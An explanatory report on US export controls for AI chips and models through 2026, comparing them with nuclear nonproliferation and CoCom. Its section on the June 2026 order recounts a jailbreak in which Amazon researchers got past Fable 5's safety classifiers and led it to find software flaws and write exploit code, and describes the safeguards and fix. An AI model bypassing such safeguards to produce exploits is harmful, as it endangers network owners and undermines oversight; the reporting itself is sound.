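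The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules in October 2023, again citing China's military modernization in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped link speed as a test, which stopped sales of the A800 and H800. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was at least 5.92. The density test prevented manufacturers from avoiding the main limit by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing Supercomputing Rules* also describes a lower band of controls, which started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density and 1,600 for denser ones.

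Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 were just under the limits for the lower band. The chip was poor for training models, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good for running them.

The 2023 rule also required licences for dozens of countries besides China, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, partly because the bureau feared that chips would pass through them to Chinese buyers. It covered any company based, or whose parent was based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a licence just as its parent did. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, names China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan among them.

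Chinese manufacturers needed high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, to make their own AI chips. In December 2024 the bureau restricted exports of this memory, including memory made in South Korea. It also added 140 organizations to the Entity List, which names foreign bodies that cannot receive American goods without a licence. Most were Chinese, but CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes that some were Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean. Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted similar controls on chipmaking equipment, got exemptions from parts of the rule.

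### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a worldwide rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Most of it was to take effect on 15 May 2025. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted American security conditions.

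The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Besides the United States, 18 countries were in the top tier and could buy almost without limit: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Most other countries were in the middle tier. Macau and the countries under an arms embargo were in the bottom tier and could expect a refusal.

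The middle tier included many countries friendly to the United States, such as Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and India. It also included the NATO members Portugal, Greece, Turkey, the Czech Republic, the three Baltic states and Poland, which hosts thousands of American soldiers. Ireland, a neutral country, was in the top tier. An alliance with the United States was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for free access to chips. The rule also split the European Union's single market, with ten members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle.

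Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. The basic cap was about three times the number of chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1 but less than half the size of the largest American clusters, so a country that relied on it alone could not have kept up with the leading American companies.

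Several exceptions loosened the caps. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* describes one for small orders, which let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without counting against the country's allocation. Trusted companies could also apply for a status with separate limits, which let a company from the middle tier build up to about 320,000 H100s' worth of capacity in a country by the end of 2027.

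Companies from top-tier countries could build data centres almost anywhere outside the bottom tier, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with 100,000 chips would have had to keep at least 50,000 at home and could have put at most 7,000 in Malaysia, for example. The trusted-company scheme therefore directed the largest data centres towards the United States and its closest partners, even where there was no risk of smuggling.

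The rule also put the first export control on model weights. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about two and a half times as many as Llama 3.1 took. Companies based in top-tier countries could receive the weights under an exception. The bureau exempted models whose weights were already public, since a licence cannot restrict access to a file that anyone can download.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, opposed the country quotas in its formal comments. Nvidia also objected publicly, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It said the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. The administration was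 still trying to discourage use of the main Chinese alternative, Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The same day, the bureau warned that using them could violate American export controls, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports.

The announcement did not repeal the Diffusion Rule, which stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Congress's auditors to decide whether the announcement, a press release, was lawful. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies weighing for themselves the risk of ignoring a rule that had not been repealed. Some older controls also became unclear, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten them. At the end of May 2026, the bureau had to confirm that the 2023 requirement still covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell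 & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

### Selling to China again

The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China twice in 2025. In April it told Nvidia that selling its H20 chip there would require a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors that this could cost it $5.5 billion in unsold stock and broken commitments. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack."

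In December 2025 President Trump went much further, announcing that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, with the United States government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and faster memory than either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January 2026. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory below a set speed from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

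The exporter must certify that American customers have enough of the chip and that making more for China will not use factory capacity needed to supply them. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and China may receive no more than half the volume that goes to American customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. It probably uses a tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

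The new ceiling is more than four times the level at which a chip first needs a licence. In October 2023 the United States stopped sales of the H800 because it was too powerful, but in January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of a better chip with the same TPP. Nvidia had meanwhile introduced the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, which China still could not buy. The policy had changed from keeping China below a fixed level to keeping it roughly a generation behind. The limit now has to rise as American chips improve, whereas a fixed limit would leave China further behind. The revenue share also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales, which is hard to reconcile with the original argument that any such chip might strengthen the Chinese army.

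### The rule in force since November 2026

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips by renting them. The bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy an H100 could therefore lawfully use thousands of them owned by someone else in a data centre in Malaysia.

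The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide significant computing power to companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. A company counts as from those places if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Officials will review applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which the bureau does not regard as a comparable threat.

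The control also applies after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents a significant amount of their capacity to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must get a licence then. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable. Given the advice of 2009 and 2014, a data centre would have had good reason to think it was acting lawfully.

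The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of what the bureau calls a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Friendly countries are not exempt, since Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States and Washington named Brazil a "major non-NATO ally" in 2019. Smuggling networks in the region give the bureau some grounds for its choice.

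Companies with an American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need this licence if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips that a Malaysian competitor could get only with a licence. The bureau may trust American companies more because it can inspect and punish them more easily, which is a fair reason if the danger is diversion. The exemption still gives American companies an advantage in five growing markets, and it is hard to tell from the rule whether that was its purpose.

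The bureau also threatened to penalise governments that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the American export system. Under the Diffusion Rule, a country would have had its quota regardless of its conduct, unless it signed an agreement. A country outside the five now has no quota, but it can lose its access.

The rules also apply to chip manufacturers such as TSMC, which must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they have acceptable evidence that it isn't. The November rule lets them accept fewer kinds of evidence when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence for AI chips. This is meant to catch companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips and try to have their own made abroad.

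Finally, the rule repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the tiers, the caps and the control on model weights. Poland and Portugal can again buy chips without a licence for their own use, and the 2023 licence requirements again apply to the countries they covered. The bureau had separately eased its controls on the United Arab Emirates in July. The rule keeps an exception for companies that make chips and the bureau's worldwide claim over chips that depend on American technology. No standing export rule now specifically covers model weights, though in June 2026 the government had used a separate order to bar foreigners from two frontier models.

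The way the rule came about suggests that officials did not all agree on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. (An executive order now requires the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports divisions within the administration over chip sales and notes that the announcement came in the week of the president's scheduled trip. The rule is "interim final", so it took effect at once, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and the bureau may still revise it.

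### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

The bureau defines a "significant" amount of computing power as more than 12,000,000 TPP. With the H100's TPP of 15,824:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

Without a licence, a data centre can therefore give companies from the embargoed countries access to at most 758 H100s or H200s, or about 333 B200s.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of the leading developers. At full speed, it would need about 20 months to do the computation used to train Llama 3.1, compared with about a month for Meta's cluster, and the model would be out of date by the time it was ready. A more efficient developer could still train a useful model on that many chips. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The same run would take about five months on 758 H100s. The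 limit prevents a developer from training a 2026 frontier model in one rented data centre, but it still allows training a model that would have been respectable two years earlier.

The limit leaves more room for running finished models. Each copy of Llama 3.1 takes eleven H100s, so 758 of the chips could hold 68 copies, enough to serve a fair number of customers.

The bureau counts data centres as one if they are "linked", meaning networked to share work as a single system. Without this provision, a Chinese company could have rented 700 chips in each of twenty buildings and trained one model across all of them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the bureau might count them as one. Unlinked sites seem to count separately, and a company that only wants to answer users' questions does not need to link its sites, because each copy of a model works on its own.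 So the limit is likely to hinder large training runs more than everyday use.

### What the bills in Congress would add

The November rule controls rented computing power indirectly, through the chips. The bureau can require a licence when someone exports a chip, moves it or changes its use, but the rental itself is still not an export. The rule does not apply to a data centre whose chips never fall under American jurisdiction.

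The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the department could regulate foreigners' use of any controlled item, not only AI chips, through the internet or a cloud service. The act would also put the November rule on firmer legal ground, since opponents could no longer argue that Congress had never given the bureau authority over cloud computing. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* names two Republicans and two Democrats behind the Senate version, which would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

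Other members of Congress have proposed measures aimed at the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a means of confirming their location, so that the bureau could check they were still where the licence said without relying on the buyer's word. The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its defence bill that year, but the final version left it out. The bureau's conditions for the H200 now serve a similar purpose. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed the AI Overwatch Act shortly after the president's decision on the H200. It would give Congress time to review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. Any of these bills that has not become law by 3 January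 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

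## What happened when Washington barred foreigners from a frontier model?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two AI models from all foreigners, including those living in the United States. The order also covered use over the internet, so it applied even though no chip or file was going abroad. The House of Representatives had voted five months earlier to give the department power over remote access, and the department acted as though it already had that power. The order lasted eighteen days.

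### Release and recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which helps both defenders and attackers of computer networks. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went on sale to the public. About 200 institutions in 15 countries had already had access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

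Several safeguards kept users from Fable 5's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) emphasizes classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block it if it looks like harmful cybersecurity work. The company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got past them would usually expose only something harmless. Before the launch, Anthropic spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, with help from the American government, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers.

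Researchers at Amazon, a member of Glasswing, then found a way round them, a technique known as a jailbreak. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to senior officials, as Nolan (2026) describes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to have a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic understood "foreign person" to include its own foreign employees.

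Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available. Checking would have been difficult even with more time, because many companies build a model into their own software, which sends it requests automatically for whichever employee is working. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned the law firm's clients that foreign staff might be using a controlled model indirectly, through a sales platform or a coding tool.

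### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter included no evidence for this. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us", a remark that IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats.

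Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that it had received only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to "read a specific codebase and fix any software flaws". It said that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that recalling every company's products over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did not object to the government having the power to block an unsafe model, but wanted that power to rest on a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

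Anthropic's later tests support it on the narrow point, since every model the company tried could write the same demonstration code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the tests are right, the order did not keep the reported behaviour from China, because a Chinese company was already supplying it. Anthropic had an interest in this result, though it also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

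Amazon had found a gap within three days of the launch, and officials may have worried less about these particular flaws than about someone else finding a larger gap that opened up everything Mythos 5 could do. Anthropic thinks such "universal" jailbreaks will probably be found eventually, although testers had found none for Fable 5. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about how much risk to accept from a gap that nobody had yet found. The government had a better case on that question than the evidence it gave Anthropic would suggest.

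But barring foreigners was an odd response to a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use as easily as a Russian officer. It was even odder for Mythos 5, which had few safeguards to bypass and was available only to partners Anthropic had vetted. Nolan also reports concerns about unauthorized Chinese access, which would better explain why the ban covered Mythos 5, but not why it shut out British or Canadian hospitals and banks.

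The choice probably had much to do with the law, since the Commerce Department controls exports but had no general power to recall an unsafe model from the American market. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that, unless the government considers wider safety rules, one-off private orders may be all the department can use.

The same commentary mentions speculation that the administration was singling Anthropic out. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Anthropic had gone to court over it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration valued Anthropic's abilities and thought the problem "should be easily resolved". The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later also suggests that it was not only pursuing a grudge.

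### A new use of export law

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. A 2018 law lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company privately that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching military intelligence services in certain countries.

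The department has sent such "is informed" letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China. They take effect at once and need no published rule, which makes them useful in an emergency. The earlier letters dealt with particular buyers, but this one covered almost all non-Americans, whatever they wanted the model for.

The letter was also new in two other ways. It treated the model itself as the controlled technology, while the Diffusion Rule had controlled only a model's weights. It also treated use over the internet as an export, which contradicted earlier advice still on the bureau's website. Mayer Brown points out that the Remote Access Security Act would hardly be necessary if the department already had this authority. The bureau's November chip rule did not repeat the claim.

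Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, and nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked the White House to lift it. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether the department had given the public notice that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked when it had first raised its concerns with Anthropic and whether the company had had a chance to fix the problem, a point on which the White House official and Anthropic had given very different impressions.

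### What the allies asked for

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was the first allied leader to publicly draw a lesson from the ban. On 14 June he told reporters in Ireland that nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He wanted Canada to diversify its suppliers.

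Keir Starmer's office lobbied Washington over the weekend to exempt Britain, but a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment (Koopman 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). American officials indicated that they were more likely to relax the order for everyone than for particular allies. British testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards, so Britain had lost access to a technology it had contributed to, as it had under the McMahon Act.

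The G7 summit opened on Monday 15 June at Evian, in the French Alps. At dinner, representatives of several member countries suggested to Lutnick a scheme that would let "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, use the most advanced American models. According to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*, they argued that better models would help the G7 defend its networks against rivals such as China. This appealed to the same interest Lutnick had given as the reason for the order.

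On the same day, Anthropic's executives met Commerce officials in Washington but did not get the restrictions lifted. On Wednesday President Emmanuel Macron led a discussion of trusted partners with the other leaders and the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, but the talks produced no agreement. Macron had planned to press for European access, according to a diplomat cited in Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* quotes a White House official who said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies".

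Neither the European Union nor Japan seems to have made a formal public protest. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had more at stake than most, because it helps protect European networks from the kind of attack that Mythos 5 can carry out. It began testing the model only on 10 September, after months of talks.

### How the order ended

Washington first eased the restrictions for American institutions. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The partners numbered more than 100 and included large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The allies had proposed much the same idea at Evian, but none of them was on the list. Lutnick credited Anthropic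 with "significant progress" on the risks (quoted in Nordqvist, *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026). The administration did not explain how it chose the partners.

Mythos, the more dangerous model, had come back first, while Fable 5 stayed off. This makes sense if the worry was about who was using the models, since Anthropic knew each Mythos customer but could not know each of Fable's millions of users.

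OpenAI announced its next models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, on the same day. It had already shown them to the government. At the government's request, it first released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration would approve these customers case by case. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, had raised the national security concerns.

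Washington made a request of OpenAI but gave Anthropic an order, and the difference mattered to both companies. OpenAI had not yet launched its models, so no customer lost a product already in use, and the company did not need to sort people by nationality. The request and the order had much the same effect on a bank in Toronto or Tokyo that wanted the newest model. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including network defenders and partners abroad.

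The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The department did not publish any conditions, so the closest thing to a public record of the terms is Anthropic's description of what it had changed and promised.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases. It admitted that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. For future models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, it promised designated government partners earlier access to the models and their safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to give them computing power for their own tests. Some of these promises continued work the company was already doing with the government.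 The June episode made such cooperation much harder for any company to refuse.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A scale like this might have given the company and the officials a clearer basis for their argument on 12 June, but they would still have had to decide what score justifies a recall.

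Mythos 5 returned to foreign users more slowly than Fable 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored it only for the approved American organizations and was still coordinating with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Foreigners were no longer legally barred from using the model, but Washington still had a say in who received it.

### Later models

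Washington does not appear to have issued another order of this kind, but allies have not fully regained the access they had. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to Britain's AISI, the first time a major model had reached the market without the institute testing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* attributes this to the Financial Times, which found that comparable American organizations received the model. In April, the institute had published tests of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack.

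Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. British officials feared that American companies were falling into line with the administration, and Keegan McBride, an analyst at the Tony Blair Institute, called it "just the start of what is to come." That may be too gloomy, because the leading American companies were not all following one policy. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra to test before that model's public release in the same month.

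## Do AI restrictions follow the same logic as nuclear nonproliferation?

Comparing AI restrictions with nuclear nonproliferation requires some way of telling which of Gavin's three missions (inhibition, containment or openness) a given AI measure serves. An order that shut out Canadian hospitals along with Russian spies looks a lot like the nuclear policy that held back West Germany along with China, but this likeness is weak evidence that the two follow the same logic. Julia Macdonald's complaint about Gavin's work, that "inhibition" explains nothing if it covers every restriction, applies to AI too.

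### Turning the three missions into a test

The missions differ most in how a government treats friendly countries. Under inhibition, the government restricts a capability no matter who would hold it. It restricts friends because of what they might do with the capability themselves, and it keeps the restriction even when it loses trade or goodwill as a result. Under containment, it restricts friends only to keep the rival from getting the goods through them. Under openness, it wants friends to have its technology because that wins customers and influence.

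Nuclear policy itself doesn't always pass this test. The United States feared that West Germany would have a bomb, not that it might give one to the Soviet Union, and it dropped the Multilateral Force even though West Germany valued it. But it set aside its objection to Pakistan's bomb once it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. An AI measure that usually met the conditions would be as good a case of inhibition as many of Gavin's own examples.

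Officials' stated reasons are useful evidence, but American export law makes them ambiguous. The 2018 act behind the chip rules states that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted this passage when it issued the Diffusion Rule. An official who cites national security may therefore mean safety from attack, staying ahead of everyone else, or both, and the law doesn't require the official to say which.

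### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration gave reasons of all three kinds on the day it issued the Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed chips by country tier. According to Axios (2025), officials presented it as a way to stop China from getting American technology through third countries, which is containment. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", which is openness. But it also praised the rule for "keeping frontier training at home". Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) that the infrastructure for frontier training would stay in the United States and closely allied countries.

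Sullivan's aim is the one that resembles inhibition, because it concerns where a capability exists and not whether China might steal it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) supports this reading. A data centre in Norway, a top-tier country, could import chips freely, but it had to promise to get American permission before using them to train a model above the rule's threshold for a company from outside the top tier. Poland was outside the top tier, so a Polish company would have needed that permission to train a frontier model on Norwegian computers, even though both countries belong to NATO.

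The bureau did give cloud companies a reason for caution about such customers, warning that the finished weights, being digital, might end up in a country that needed a licence to receive them. Poland was one of those countries, so the warning covered a Polish company taking its own model home. The rule also applied to models that foreigners trained abroad on chips made with American technology. A Swiss company that trained a model in Zurich on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil.

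The Diffusion Rule's top tier is evidence that AI restrictions follow a different logic. It included Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which had considered building a nuclear bomb during the Cold War (Germany as West Germany). Nuclear inhibition was aimed at the friends most able to build the weapon, while the Diffusion Rule gave the friends most able to build frontier models nearly everything they could want. The White House said it had chosen these places for their "robust technology protection regimes", so the test was whether they would let the technology leak.

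It is unknown whether Washington would have kept the rule if doing so had required sacrifices. President Biden left office a week after the bureau issued it, and the Trump administration dropped it amid protests that, according to Morrison Foerster, came from both industry and American partners. The rule's text fairly clearly applied inhibition to the middle tier, at least for training the largest models, and openness to the top tier. But because the rule was never enforced, it is weak evidence of a grand strategy.

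### The June 2026 order

The order against Anthropic's two models had the widest reach of any AI measure so far, since it covered foreigners of every nationality. But the reason Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave, fear of Chinese and Russian military intelligence, was one of containment, and no official publicly suggested that Britain or Canada would misuse the models. The law may also have shaped this reason, because one of the powers Lutnick used required him to mention military intelligence services regardless of his other concerns.

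Some of what followed fits inhibition better. Washington refused to make an exception for Britain, and the institutions it let back in were all American. Other facts suggest there was no strategy. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, so officials may have recalled a product they had cleared days before. In an executive order earlier that month, the administration had boasted of removing constraints on AI developers, and Just Security called the directive a "remarkable contrast" with the administration's earlier hands-off approach.

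The order also left Americans free to use the models until Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Congress went further in 1946, when the McMahon Act also gave the government ownership of fissile material, so that private Americans could not build a bomb either. A government that feared the capability itself would have to worry about American users. Lutnick probably used export law, which sorts people by nationality, because it was the most readily available tool. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes him stretching that law.

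The order's effects look like inhibition, but its stated reason looks like containment. It lasted eighteen days, too short to show whether Washington would have accepted the loss of goodwill. It is the hardest of the measures to classify, and it may have been an emergency product recall that fits none of Gavin's missions.

### The November 2026 rule and the promotion of exports

The chip rule of November 2026 is much easier to classify as containment. The Bureau of Industry and Security called its control on rented computing power "a logical extension of existing controls" on companies from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and said it would undermine those companies' ability to train advanced models. The Bureau justified the licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand by the risk that chips would leak from them. The rule did not limit what a Brazilian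 company could train with chips it had lawfully bought, and it repealed the special treatment of countries like Poland and the control on weights. It treats third countries as routes to China, as containment predicts.

But it was only partial containment. In January, the same administration had agreed to consider selling China the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Washington did not ask for a share of the revenue from computers sold to Soviet laboratories during the Cold War.

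American officials have meanwhile tried to sell more AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote packages of American chips, models and software to foreign buyers, partly so that those buyers would depend less on technology from America's adversaries. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule, it again said it was committed to "the global adoption of American technology". There is little reason to doubt this openness, since the officials' statements closely match the companies' interests.

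But selling a product can also be a way to keep buyers from making it themselves. Until the 1970s, cheap American uranium fuel left customers little reason to build enrichment plants. An AI customer who rents an American model gets its answers but not its weights, and one who buys American chips needs American permission to buy the next generation. Lutnick's hope that Chinese developers would "get addicted" to American technology was a cruder version of the same idea. Buyers could not tell whether a government was promoting exports to keep them from building their own technology or to make money. Only internal documents could reveal the motive, and for AI these are not yet public.

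### CoCom, the rival precedent

If containment explains most of the chip controls, their closest ancestor is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), not the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, the United States set up the committee in 1949 with most of its NATO allies to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and Japan joined later. It rested on a "gentlemen's agreement" because some members did not want to publicize their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, which came to include computers, telecommunications systems, metalworking machines and generating equipment. A sister committee, ChinCom, did the same for exports to China.

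CoCom let allies share the technology. A West German company could buy, use and improve the best machine tools in the world, provided it did not sell them to Moscow. Nuclear inhibition restricted allies too. In 1965 Washington refused France a CDC 6600 computer, even though France was a CoCom member in good standing. The Johnson administration feared that the computer would help France build nuclear weapons, not that France would pass it to the Russians.

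Breadth alone is therefore a poor sign of inhibition, since controls meant to contain a rival also spread. CoCom's members meant to ban only goods of military value, much as Sullivan later promised "a high fence" around "a small yard". The list grew whenever fear rose, notably after the outbreak of the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1976 the Bucy Report, an official American study, argued that know-how mattered more than products. It even favoured controls on ordinary commercial computers, because using them gave Soviet society the "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. The Pentagon then drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. Controls on AI have grown in a similar way, from chips to memory to rented computing power. They could come to cover most of the world even if no one in Washington wanted to hold back Malaysia as an end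 in itself.

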